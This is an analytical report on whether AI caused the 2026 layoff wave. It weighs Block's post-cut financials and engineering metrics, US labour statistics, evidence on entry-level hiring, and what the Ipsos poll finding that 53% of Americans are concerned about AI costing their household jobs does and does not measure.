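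Other states have since gone further than New York. Connecticut's rule on disclosing AI's part in layoffs took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that it leaves existing penalties unchanged. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

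New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require much more disclosure. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it on 27 August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Listed companies, and others with more than 50 employees, would have to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The count of unfilled vacancies would capture the slower hiring that Simon describes, which layoff notices do not record.

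## What the companies did after the cuts

Disclosure laws rely on employers to report their own reasons for layoffs. A company's conduct in the months after a layoff is a separate test of the stated reason, because we would expect different conduct depending on the real reason.

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| AI replaced the work | output holds up with fewer staff, and the jobs stay closed |
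| The cut made room for investment in AI | AI spending and AI hiring rise |
| AI was a pretext | the jobs return, move to cheaper countries or go to contractors, or the business proves weak |

The test is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming one. A company that had hired too many people could also dismiss them, keep up its output and never refill the jobs, all without AI. Block is the most useful company to check because it cut the largest share of its staff, said plainly that AI was the reason and has since published three sets of quarterly results.

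### Block's growth after February

The figures up to March 2026 come from Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its May letter to shareholders. The figures for the next two quarters come from PYMNTS's *Block’s AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Adjusted operating income leaves out restructuring charges and some legal costs.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
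|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% | $480 million |
| October to December 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | $588 million |
| January to March 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% | $728 million |
| April to June 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $864 million |
| July to September 2026 | $3.23 billion | 22% | $923 million |

These results make it very unlikely that Dorsey blamed AI to hide a failing business. Block raised its forecast for 2026 in May, August and November. However, it expects growth to slow to about 16% in the last quarter of the year, and to 15% in 2027 (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*).

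However, much of the growth came from lending. Cash App customers borrowed $19 billion from July to September, 40% more than a year earlier. Block counts the money it loses on bad loans as an operating expense, so those losses do not reduce gross profit. Shaju and Srivastava report that losses on loans and other payments owed to the company rose 65.6%, to $601.7 million. That increase of about $238 million was equal to about two fifths of the increase in gross profit. If each year's losses are subtracted from its gross profit, growth was about 14% instead of 22%.

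The Square business is a better guide to whether the smaller company could still serve its customers, because it relies less on consumer loans. Its gross profit rose 9% in the first quarter, 13% in the second and 14% in the third. A one-time tariff refund added about two percentage points to the second-quarter figure, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a one-off payment a year earlier roughly offset it.

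### Gross profit per employee

Abdullahi's *More Tech Layoffs* reports that Dorsey's target for Block is more than $2 million in gross profit per person. Block is on course to meet it, since its 2026 forecast of $12.63 billion in gross profit works out to $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees.

Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and it promised in the February letter to cut its workforce to just under 6,000.

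- Before the cut, $2,872 million ÷ 10,205 employees = about $281,000 per employee for the quarter.
- After the cut, $3,230 million ÷ 6,000 employees = about $538,000.
- With the smaller workforce but no growth, $2,872 million ÷ 6,000 employees = about $479,000.

Block's gross profit per employee rose by 91%, or $257,000. More than three quarters of that increase, $197,000, would have occurred even if gross profit had not grown. The remaining $60,000 reflects growth in gross profit, much of it from lending. These figures are approximate because they use Block's planned headcount of 6,000.

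The same arithmetic applies to any company that cuts jobs and keeps its revenue steady.

| Company | Share of staff cut | Automatic rise in revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 10% | 11% |
| Coinbase | 14% | 16% |
| Intuit | 17% | 20% |
| Cloudflare | 20% | 25% |
| Block | 41% | 70% |

Intuit's revenue per employee would rise 20%, even though its executives said AI had nothing to do with its layoffs. A rise in revenue per employee therefore shows only that revenue did not fall along with the workforce, not that AI replaced anyone.

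Revenue can hold up for other reasons too. Customers keep paying for software that dismissed employees wrote, and the effects of neglected maintenance or poor support may take more than two quarters to appear. *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’* (Estrada, 2026) also mentions market conditions, new products and cost control.

Contractors can also distort the figure. Block's annual report says the company uses temporary employees and consultants, but its total of 10,205 covers only full-time employees. If Block had hired 1,000 contractors to do some of the old work, counting them would lower the third-quarter figure from $538,000 per worker to about $461,000.

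A direct count of work avoids most of these problems, so Salesforce's figures from 2025 are still more informative than anything in Block's accounts.

### What Block's engineers produced

Block reported that by mid-April the number of changes per engineer to its live software was more than 2.5 times the January level. If engineering shrank by the same 41% as the whole company, the remaining engineers were making almost 50% more changes in total than the full team had made in January. Block also reported that Square released 130 features in the first half of the year, more than three times as many as in the same months of 2025.

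The quality of Block's software did not seem to suffer after the layoffs. Block reported that the rate of incidents following a software change was more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and that the rate kept falling in the two months after the layoffs. AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes in early April. One of them, Builderbot, was making 15% of all changes almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to release them.

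This is the best evidence in Block's favour, and it goes well beyond what Dorsey offered in February, but it has limits. Changes can range from one line to a thousand, and AI tools may encourage engineers to split their work into smaller pieces. Block credited the fall in incidents partly to a broader effort to improve reliability, and most of the quarter had passed before it announced the layoffs. In August, Block said changes per engineer had risen 150% since the start of the year, which is the same 2.5 times it had reported in April. Most of the gain had therefore come by six or seven weeks after the workforce shrank.

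The measures also cover only engineering. Block has published nothing comparable for recruiting, legal work or management, so the measures cannot show whether AI took over the jobs of laid-off employees who did not write code.

Dorsey, like Marc Benioff at Salesforce, had a commercial reason to talk up these gains. In August, Dorsey told analysts that the speed of Block's product releases was the "biggest proof point", and cited the example of Buzz, a platform where employees and AI agents work together. Block now sells software based on Buzz to other companies, and expects its first revenue directly from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026.

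### Where the savings went

Block expects the layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year after other costs, and plans to reinvest some of the savings, according to Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. That is roughly $190,000 to $214,000 for each of the 4,200 jobs. The restructuring had cost $495 million by the end of September, so the savings would cover that cost in about seven months.

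A saving of that size comes to $200 million to $225 million a quarter. If the layoffs were already saving the full amount in the third quarter, they could account for nearly half of the $443 million increase in Block's adjusted operating income from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending, but that seems to understate the effect of the smaller payroll.

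Block's spending on product development fell by 17% in the second quarter and by 11% in the third, to $636 million. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese business news service 商傳媒, concluded from the third-quarter fall and higher gross profit that AI and automation were filling the gap left by the dismissed staff. The figures don't support that conclusion, because Block earned more chiefly from loans and could have reduced development spending by cancelling projects.

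Little evidence suggests that Block cut jobs to pay for AI on the scale Meta did. It spent $31 million on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, against $32 million a year earlier. Software and cloud costs rose, but by less than the drop in product teams' pay. Spending on sales and marketing rose more, growing 22% in the first quarter, excluding restructuring costs, and Block hired more field salespeople in the United States and abroad.

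Block thus resembles Cloudflare, which also protected its salespeople. Meta's staff transfers and capital spending fit the investment explanation better.

### Rehiring and a second round at Block

Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that Block rehired about four people within weeks of the February layoffs. One said the company had told him his dismissal was a "clerical error". Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs* describes a recruiter who returned after his manager appealed to senior leaders, and a technical lead who said he had persuaded them to rehire some teammates because critical work was understaffed.

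Four people are about 0.1% of those dismissed, far too few to count as a reversal. But the technical lead's account suggests that Block had not worked out, team by team, what AI could take over. A company that had done so carefully would have been less likely to leave critical work understaffed.

On 4 November, the day after it reported its third-quarter results, Block told employees in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations that it was eliminating more roles. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says the company did not disclose how many.

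In February, Dorsey had defended a single deep cut by saying that "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale". The second round suggests that he misjudged how many people Block would need, or that its tools had improved since. AI could plausibly take over more work in customer support and routine risk checks, because both consist of many similar tasks that a company can count. Pandemic over-hiring is a weak explanation for the second round, since Block had already shed two fifths of its staff that year, but a wish for higher profits would explain it as well as AI does.

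Block's November message no longer named AI, referring instead to "using better tools to handle routine tasks". The argument was much the same as in February, but a strict count of AI-attributed cuts would exclude the second round.

Cloudflare's conduct will be harder to interpret, because Matthew Prince guessed that its workforce would grow in 2027. Sceptics could fairly treat that growth as proof that AI had been a pretext only if Cloudflare refilled the finance, compliance and management jobs it had cut. Hiring engineers and salespeople instead would be consistent with what Prince said the company would do.

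### Klarna's reversal

The best-known reversal was at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, and it happened before the wave of cuts began. In February 2024, Klarna said that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

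Klarna kept the assistant and hired few people compared with the 700, so its experience is poor evidence that AI had done none of the work. It shows that a company can correctly count the conversations AI handles and still overestimate how many people it can do without, because the conversations AI handles badly may matter most to customers. Klarna took more than a year to admit the problem publicly, and by December 2026 only nine months had passed since Block's large cut and seven since Cloudflare's.

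In April 2025, Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, published a survey of more than 1,000 senior business leaders. In the survey, 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55%, or about a fifth of the whole sample, said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies.

Orgvue's customers buy its software partly to avoid such mistakes, so Orgvue benefits if the mistakes seem common. Leaders who admit to a wrong decision may also mean that their company dismissed the wrong people, chose the wrong moment or handled the process badly. The survey shows that regret was common before October 2025, but not how many employers reopened the jobs.

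### Microsoft's denial

In July 2026, Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs and said that AI was not replacing them. Less than five months earlier, Dorsey had predicted that most companies would follow Block within a year.

Microsoft sells AI assistants to other businesses, so a claim that they had done the work of 4,800 people would have been a powerful advertisement. That makes its denial more credible. But by July the company also had reason to avoid the subject, because Reuters had published its poll a month earlier.

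Microsoft's denial covers only the replacement of workers by AI, so the company could still have cut jobs to spend the salaries on data centres. Intuit's executives had gone further in May, denying that their company's layoffs had any link to AI.

Employers had increasingly named AI as the reason for layoffs between 2024 and early 2026, but Intuit, Microsoft and Block (in its November message) avoided doing so.

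## What US employment statistics show

Official statistics should reflect layoffs once workers leave the payroll, whatever reason employers give. When Reuters published its poll in June 2026, the latest figures showed little sign of trouble. US employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, and unemployment was 4.3%.

That gain does not rule out heavy layoffs, because it is the small difference between how many people were hired and how many left their jobs. Employers hired about 5.2 million people in May while 5.1 million left, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. AI could have put tens of thousands of people out of work while total employment still rose.

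### AI-attributed cuts and all US layoffs

The same survey estimates that employers laid off or dismissed 1,708,000 people in May. The total includes people fired for poor work and those whose temporary or seasonal jobs ended, as well as those who lost jobs in mass layoffs.

- Cuts attributed to AI: 38,579 ÷ 1,708,000 = 2.3%
- All announced cuts: 97,006 ÷ 1,708,000 = 5.7%

Even in the record month, employers attributed the equivalent of about one in 44 layoffs to AI. From February to May, the share was 1.1%, or about 80,000 out of 7 million.

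The true share was probably lower, because announced cuts include vacant posts, jobs abroad and cuts planned for later. Even if employers had failed to cite AI for two thirds of the layoffs it caused, the share would have been less than 7%.

The survey is too imprecise to detect a change of this size. Its estimate of layoffs rose by 41,000 between April and May, more than all the cuts employers attributed to AI in May, but the Bureau still described layoffs as unchanged. The estimate had risen by 170,000 in March and fallen by 217,000 in April.

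Many people who received notice in May would have left the payroll later, but layoffs did not surge in the months that followed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put them at 1.8 million in June and 1.7 million in July. Advisor Perspectives' *JOLTS and the Business Cycle* put them at 1.6 million in October. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) described October's rate, 1% of all jobs, as near historic lows.

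The cuts were also too small to move the unemployment rate much. Trading Economics' *job layoffs and discharges* lists 162.8 million employed people in May, which at 4.3% unemployment implies a labour force of about 170 million. Even if all of the roughly 125,000 cuts attributed to AI from October to May had been American layoffs and nobody had found another job, they would have added 0.07 percentage points to unemployment, less than the tenth of a point to which the Bureau rounds the rate. By October unemployment had fallen to 4.1%.

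### Layoffs in the information sector

A wave of layoffs led by technology companies should be easier to see in figures for their own industries. The Bureau's information sector includes software publishers, telecommunications and media. Employers in that sector laid off 51,000 people in May 2026, or 1.8% of its jobs, compared with 34,000, or 1.2%, a year earlier. Layoffs also exceeded 50,000 in each month from February to April 2026.

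This is the clearest sign of the AI-attributed layoffs in the official data, though it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI. The survey does not record employers' reasons for layoffs, and media companies have long had other problems. The sector accounts for only 3% of US layoffs, so a sharp rise there barely changes the total.

Large workplaces showed no similar rise. Those with at least 1,000 employees laid off 144,000 people in May, 12,000 fewer than a year earlier. These figures are an imperfect measure of layoffs at large companies because the survey classifies each workplace by its own size, so a small office of a very large company counts as small.

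More specific layoff announcements would make such checks easier. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers that cite AI to say which work it changes. Researchers could then examine employment in those occupations instead of across a whole industry.

### Announcements after May

Employers attributed far fewer cuts to AI over the summer and early autumn, then many more in November. The December report by Challenger, Gray & Christmas gives the totals in the table. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives the AI figures for November and for the year. The row for June to October is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the figures for the year.

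| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 397,755 | 87,714 | 22% |
| June to October | 219,434 | 33,687 | 15% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI-attributed cuts averaged about 6,700 a month from June to October, less than a fifth of May's figure, so the trend from January to May did not continue. October had at most about 1,300, since 中财网 reports that November's number was more than 16 times as high. The 2026 total was still 160% higher than in the first 11 months of 2025.

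Employers outside technology drove the November increase. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while consumer products companies announced 16,807 and insurers a record 5,711. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that consumer products makers and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". Market and economic conditions remained the leading reason, cited for a third of all cuts.

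A large job-cut announcement can have almost no effect on monthly employment if the cuts are spread over several years. Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, so its plan may explain much of the increase both there and in consumer products. Even if the plan accounted for all 16,807 cuts in consumer products, spreading them evenly to the end of 2030 would give only about 340 a month, some of them probably outside the United States.

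### What economists and executives estimated

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on jobs without relying on employers' announcements. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI reduced employment in the most exposed industries by a net 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month in 2025. This figure includes positions that employers left unfilled and subtracts any jobs gained.

The Goldman Sachs estimate comes to between 60,000 and 120,000 jobs over a year, compared with the 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The two figures are similar in size but measure different things, so neither confirms the other. If the estimate is right, AI's effect was real but small compared with an economy that added 172,000 jobs in a single month. The estimate covers 2025, so it excludes the large 2026 cuts at Block, Meta and Cloudflare.

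A survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia also suggests that AI has had little effect on employment so far. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the results in February 2026. More than 80% of the firms said AI had had no impact on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the firms surveyed expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% over the next three.

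If US companies matched the average forecast, 0.7% of about 135 million private-sector jobs would be roughly 950,000, or 26,000 a month for three years. The forecast is consistent with the Harvard Business Review survey, in which far more executives had cut staff in anticipation of AI than because of AI they were using.

Executives may not know what staffing at their companies would have been without AI. A manager who decides not to replace a departing analyst may see the decision as ordinary cost-cutting, even if AI made it possible. Their answers may therefore miss some of AI's effect on hiring.

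### How jobs can disappear without layoffs

A company can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. In May 2026, 1.3% of finance and insurance employees quit. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would lose 13 people a month. If it replaced only half of them, it would have about 75 fewer employees after a year, a 7.5% reduction, which is larger than Cisco's. The company would not have to file a layoff notice, and the Bureau would not count the lost jobs as layoffs. The Challenger count would include them only if the company announced a plan to cut jobs.

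Employers that hire less instead of laying people off avoid severance pay, bad publicity and the risk of dismissing someone they turn out to need. Reduced hiring harms job seekers, especially those without experience, who cannot easily tell whether AI is the reason a job was never advertised.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the US would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The actual number was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. The two groups think employers have already cut back hiring on a large scale, and wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place."

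White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when it was about 32.6 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The trend line for white-collar employment is now some 800,000 above its April 2023 level, which puts actual employment about 1.5 million below trend. About half of that gap consists of jobs that were never created and so could not have been cut.

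Layoffs attributed to AI are much too few to explain the gap of 1.5 million. 中财网 puts the total since Challenger, Gray & Christmas began counting them in 2023 at 214,218. Even if all were white-collar jobs in the United States, they would equal 14% of the gap. The higher Goldman Sachs estimate of 10,000 jobs a month would add up to 420,000 over the three and a half years from April 2023, or 28% of the gap. Applying that rate to the whole period probably overstates AI's effect in 2023 and may understate it in 2026.

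The Bureau's survey somewhat supports the hiring explanation. The table compares May 2025 with May 2026 in three groups of industries with many office jobs. "Other departures" are mostly resignations, but also include retirements and transfers.

| Industry | Layoffs | Hires | Other departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 34,000 to 51,000 | 78,000 to 80,000 | 47,000 to 39,000 |
| Finance and insurance | 21,000 to 28,000 | 147,000 to 123,000 | 113,000 to 99,000 |
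| Professional and business services | 414,000 to 411,000 | 1,043,000 to 960,000 | 609,000 to 512,000 |
| All three | 469,000 to 490,000 | 1,268,000 to 1,163,000 | 769,000 to 650,000 |

Hiring fell by 105,000, five times as much as layoffs rose. Someone watching only layoffs would have missed most of the change.

But other departures fell even more, by 119,000. When fewer people quit, employers have fewer posts to refill, so they hire less even if they want as many staff as before. The three groups still hired slightly more people in May 2026 than they lost. Low hiring may also discourage quitting, because people have fewer jobs to move to, so the figures can't show which fell first. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, described the job market in May as "definitely not broken" but "not really moving".

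### Young workers in exposed occupations

If employers are using AI to avoid hiring, people starting their careers should be hurt first. Their employment is a better test of this than the 1.5 million gap, because researchers can compare them with older workers in the same occupations and even at the same companies.

In an August 2025 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University ranked occupations by how far AI could do their tasks, then used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age group from late 2022. After accounting for changes affecting each employer as a whole, they found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Built In's *Can New Graduates Compete With AI?* cites the study as early evidence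 that entry-level opportunities are shrinking.

Adjusting for each employer matters because many companies exposed to AI had other problems. The method would remove the effect of high interest rates on a software company that hired fewer people of every age, but not on one that cut junior hiring first.

Later research found similar patterns. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* reports that Anthropic research published in March 2026 pointed to slower hiring of younger workers into some exposed roles, with limited effects on overall unemployment. In September, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reported new data suggesting that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, faced a job market as tough as in a major recession. Irwin and Brown also report from the November study that, in industries that use AI widely,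 the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed across the broader economy.

The most serious rival explanation is remote work. McKinsey Quarterly reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, because novices are harder to train at a distance. This would produce nearly the same pattern as AI, since jobs that people can do from home on a computer are often jobs AI can help with, and experienced staff need less training in either case. Controlling for changes at each employer would not separate the two explanations if a company that works remotely still hires experienced people.

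The timing fits AI somewhat better than remote work as an explanation, since remote work spread in 2020 and employment among young workers began to decline in late 2022. But employers were hiring so heavily in 2021 and early 2022 that they may have accepted the difficulty of training people remotely until demand for workers weakened. A stronger test would compare AI-exposed occupations that returned to the office with similar ones that stayed remote.

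According to McKinsey Quarterly, Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear effect of AI across the whole economy but considered the widening gap between younger and older graduates consistent with an effect on early careers. These findings are compatible because people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a substantial share of their jobs without changing national employment much.

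### Other reasons for the shortage of office jobs

Researchers from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap, and named higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. Both were under way before AI tools could do much office work. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand.

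An earlier analysis by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, covers finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9% by early 2026. ChatGPT also appeared in November 2022, so AI cannot have ended the growth, but it may have kept employment from recovering.

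Before the pandemic, these industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year, so even a few years without growth would leave employment far below that trend. The size of the gap depends on assuming the trend would have continued. Anything that has slowed office hiring since 2019 adds to the gap, whether or not AI was involved.

Weak demand does not explain the fall in employment well, at least for the industries as a whole, because their output kept growing. Levanon argued that these industries had become the main source of a national surge in productivity. If he is right, Oxford Economics' argument from slowing productivity growth is much weaker. But rising productivity does not prove that AI was responsible, since shedding surplus staff also raises it. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a summary of the analysis, lists corrections to over-hiring and simpler operations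 alongside automation.

Digital Watch's *White-collar jobs hold steady as automation concerns grow* reports that job losses were concentrated in roles that are easy to automate, while legal, engineering and consulting work grew. High interest rates alone do not explain this pattern. The growth in engineering and consulting is also hard to explain if AI is simply replacing workers, since it can do many tasks in both fields.

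Job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services in October 2026, according to Irwin. These increases pose a new difficulty for the explanation that AI is discouraging employers from hiring, because these industries are among those where the effect should appear. However, the hiring rate across the economy did not change, and openings vary widely from month to month. Openings in professional and business services had risen by 426,000 in April, but hiring there in May was still lower than a year earlier.

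## What the 53% figure measures

The 53% comes from the household question, which asked people about job losses that might still happen. Employment statistics count jobs that people have already lost or that employers never filled. Someone could be very concerned when no one in their household was at risk of losing a job, or unconcerned shortly before a layoff.

### The question and the answers

Ipsos (2026) published the questionnaire with the results. The firm asked, "How concerned are you, if at all, with the following?" and listed several items about AI. One was that AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work".

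| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 35% | 21% | 27% | 27% |
| Somewhat concerned | 26% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Not very concerned | 20% | 25% | 21% | 22% |
| Not at all concerned | 12% | 21% | 13% | 15% |
| Not sure | 6% | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Skipped the question | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Concerned (net) | 61% | 47% | 51% | 53% |
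| Not concerned (net) | 32% | 46% | 34% | 37% |

The 53% combines "very concerned" (27%) and "somewhat concerned" (25%), which add up to 52% only because of rounding. For example, exact figures of 27.3% and 25.4% would round to 27% and 25%, but their sum of 52.7% would round to 53%. Among independents and others, the same two rounded figures are reported with a total of 51%, so the exact figures there must have been slightly lower.

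Only 15% of respondents chose "not at all concerned", though Reuters wrote that 37% did not worry about this "at all". The other 22% chose "not very concerned", which leaves room for some worry. The mistake makes Americans look more sharply divided than they were, since nearly half chose the milder answers, "somewhat" or "not very" concerned.

The question is also about a possibility, with no stated likelihood or time frame. Someone with a large mortgage may be very concerned about losing their job even if the chance is one in fifty, while someone who expects AI to take over their job in 20 years may feel little concern today. The 53% is therefore not the share of Americans who expect someone in their household to lose a job to AI.

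### Whose jobs the question covers

Ipsos asked about the whole household, so people without jobs could also express concern. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025) found that 61% of US adults worked for pay in September 2025 and 21% were retired. If the Ipsos sample was similar, about four in ten respondents had no paid job. Many of them could still worry about the job of a spouse, parent or adult child at home.

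This wording raises the result, because a household with two workers has two jobs to worry about. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried technology could make their own job obsolete. If each worker in a couple independently had a 27% chance of being worried, at least one of them would be worried in 47% of couples (1 − 0.73 × 0.73). Real couples probably share many worries, which would lower that figure.

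The wording also lowers the result because some households contain no workers and the question had no "does not apply" answer. A retired widow who lives alone has no job at stake, so she would probably choose "not at all concerned", the same answer a surgeon might give if she thinks no software could do her work. If a fifth of adults lived in households without workers and none of them was concerned, the 53% would amount to 66% of everyone else.

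Even questions limited to people's own jobs can give very different results. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), conducted in the first days of June, about 70% of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs. A slightly different question could have produced a headline figure very different from 53%.

### How Ipsos chose the sample

Ipsos questioned the 4,531 adults in English, using its KnowledgePanel, a group of people who regularly answer its surveys online. The panel is probability-based, which means people cannot sign themselves up. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), which reports a different survey from the same month, explains that the firm picks home addresses at random from a US Postal Service list and invites the residents to join. Ipsos gives a tablet and an internet connection to those who are not online. This matters in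 a poll about technology because an ordinary online survey would miss people who avoid the internet.

Ipsos then gave slightly more weight to answers from under-represented groups and slightly less to those from over-represented groups. It adjusted for age, gender, race, education, income, region, party, 2024 vote and whether people lived in a metropolitan area. Errors in the political balance would have had little effect on the household question. If the weighted sample had had five percentage points too many Democrats and five too few Republicans, the 53% would have been only 0.7 points too high.

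The margin of error was 1.5 percentage points, which Reuters rounded to 2. At the 95% confidence level, this puts the share of concerned adults between about 51.5% and 54.5%, so a small majority was concerned. The margin accounts only for random variation in who was sampled, not for the effects of the question's wording or of leaving out people who could not take the survey in English.

### Worry about other people's jobs

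Many more people were concerned about AI in general than about their own household.

| Item | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Concerned (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating jobs in some professions | 41% | 33% | 75% |
| The increased use of AI | 38% | 35% | 73% |
| AI putting me or someone in my household out of work | 27% | 25% | 53% |

The first and last rows differ by 22 points, so at least 22% of adults were concerned about jobs in some professions but did not say they were concerned about their own household. They may have thought their own jobs were safe, or had no job to lose.

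These people weren't necessarily fooling themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone would have reason to be concerned about some professions, but most households would lose no jobs. Someone who had read about translators or call-centre staff losing work could also easily agree with the item about professions, while the household question requires people to connect AI to a particular person they live with.

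The 75% may mainly reflect general unease with AI rather than concern about jobs. Almost the same share, 73%, were concerned about the increased use of AI, an item that does not mention work. Some people who dislike AI may say they are concerned about anything it might do, including eliminating jobs. The household question filters out many of them, so it is the better measure of personal worry about work, though general unease with AI probably raises its figure too.

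### Party, age and education

Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about their household. The whole difference comes from those who were very concerned, who made up 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans. Another 26% of each group were somewhat concerned. The margins of error were 2.7 points for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

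Among respondents who gave an opinion, 60% of independents and others were concerned, compared with 66% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. Among all respondents, the share of independents and others who were concerned was 51%, closer to the Republican figure than to the Democratic one, partly because 15% of independents and others were unsure or skipped the question.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was widest on the household question, where one might expect more agreement because people know the facts about their own homes. It was 14 points on that question, compared with 12 on jobs in some professions and 9 on the increased use of AI.

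Differences in education can explain little of the party gap. Reuters pointed out that the Democratic Party attracts more college graduates, who may more often have office jobs that AI can do, but it also reported that concern about the household was spread fairly evenly by education, age and gender. Using AI does not explain the gap either, since 38% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said they used it regularly. Politics may play a part, because people who think the economy is badly managed may worry more about every threat to their jobs. Only 4% of Democrats approved of President Donald Trump's handling of the economy, compared with 66% of Republicans.

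The even spread of worry by age is surprising, because worry that closely followed risk should vary noticeably with age. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied, AI-exposed jobs had become scarcer for the youngest workers but not for older ones, and most people over 65 have no job to lose.

However, the household wording could hide some of that difference. A retired father who lives with his 23-year-old daughter can worry about her job, and a student can worry about a parent's. Ipsos published results by party but not by age, gender or education, so the only public description of those splits is Reuters' phrase "fairly evenly", which could mean a gap of two points or six.

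### The missing baseline

We can't tell whether the layoffs raised the 53% figure without an earlier result from the same question, and there probably isn't one. Ipsos gives each question a code that appears to end with the year it was introduced. The household question's code, TM3428Y26, suggests 2026, while the code for the item on the increased use of AI, TM3145Y23, suggests 2023. Questions about two candidates in the 2026 Senate elections have numbers just below the household question's, so Ipsos may well have written them all for this poll.

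The codes are not conclusive, since Ipsos could have asked a similar question under another number. But Reuters' story supports the same conclusion. Reuters compared concern about the increased use of AI with a 2023 result, but gave no earlier figure for the household question, even though that question was in the headline. Reuters would have had good reason to print an earlier figure if it had known of one.

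Without an earlier poll for comparison, the 53% figure doesn't show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same. It might have been 40% or 55% before Amazon's first round of layoffs in October 2025.

Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports the nearest earlier result about jobs. In August 2025, two months before the wave of announcements began, 71% of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", based on a sample of 4,446 adults from the same panel. The 75% in June 2026 is four points higher, a difference chance would not easily produce. But the later item was also easier to agree with, because someone may expect AI to eliminate jobs in some professions without thinking that too many people will be out of work permanently.

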